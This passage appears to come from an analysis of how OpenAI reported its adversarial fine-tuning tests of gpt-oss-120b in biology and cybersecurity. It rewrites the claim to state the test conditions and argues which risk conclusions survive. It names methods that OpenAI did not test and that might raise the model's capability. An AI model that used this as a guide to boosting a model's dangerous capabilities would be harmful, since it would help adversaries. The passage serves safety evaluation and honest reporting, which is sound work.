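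In August 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged that the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b it reviewed had not reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity. The tests assumed an adversary with strong machine-learning skills and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to train a similar model from scratch. OpenAI has not published what it spent on the tests. It trained one version on public, internal and synthetic biology data of unstated size, and another on 264 security challenges that included no real-world zero-days. The models used basic scaffolds with a browser or a terminal. OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each security challenge and measured success within 12 attempts, with no published token limit. No version completed any of the five cyber ranges unaided. OpenAI did not test larger training sets, scaffolds with sub-agents and persistent memory, or further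 pretraining on the biology material it had filtered out. The scores are lower bounds, and an adversary who uses one of these methods may do better.

This is much longer than the original, but a company could put the first and last sentences in its summary and the rest directly below it. OpenAI could fill most of the gaps from its own records without running another experiment.

The argument that a less capable group would struggle to make gpt-oss dangerous in biology still holds after the rewording, because it rests on OpenAI's advantages over such a group. It is weaker for a well-funded laboratory that could use its own experimental data, which OpenAI did not have.

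In cybersecurity, OpenAI can still argue that gpt-oss was far from automating attacks on well-defended networks, because that argument depends on how far the model fell short, not on how thoroughly it was trained. Under the rewording, OpenAI cannot make the stronger claim that a well-funded adversary would also have failed, since such an adversary could have paid for approaches that OpenAI did not test.

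The argument about marginal risk in biology still holds, with the qualifications OpenAI already gave it. In cybersecurity, the claim that gpt-oss added little still depends on the model's weak absolute performance, and therefore on the same lower bounds for its capability.
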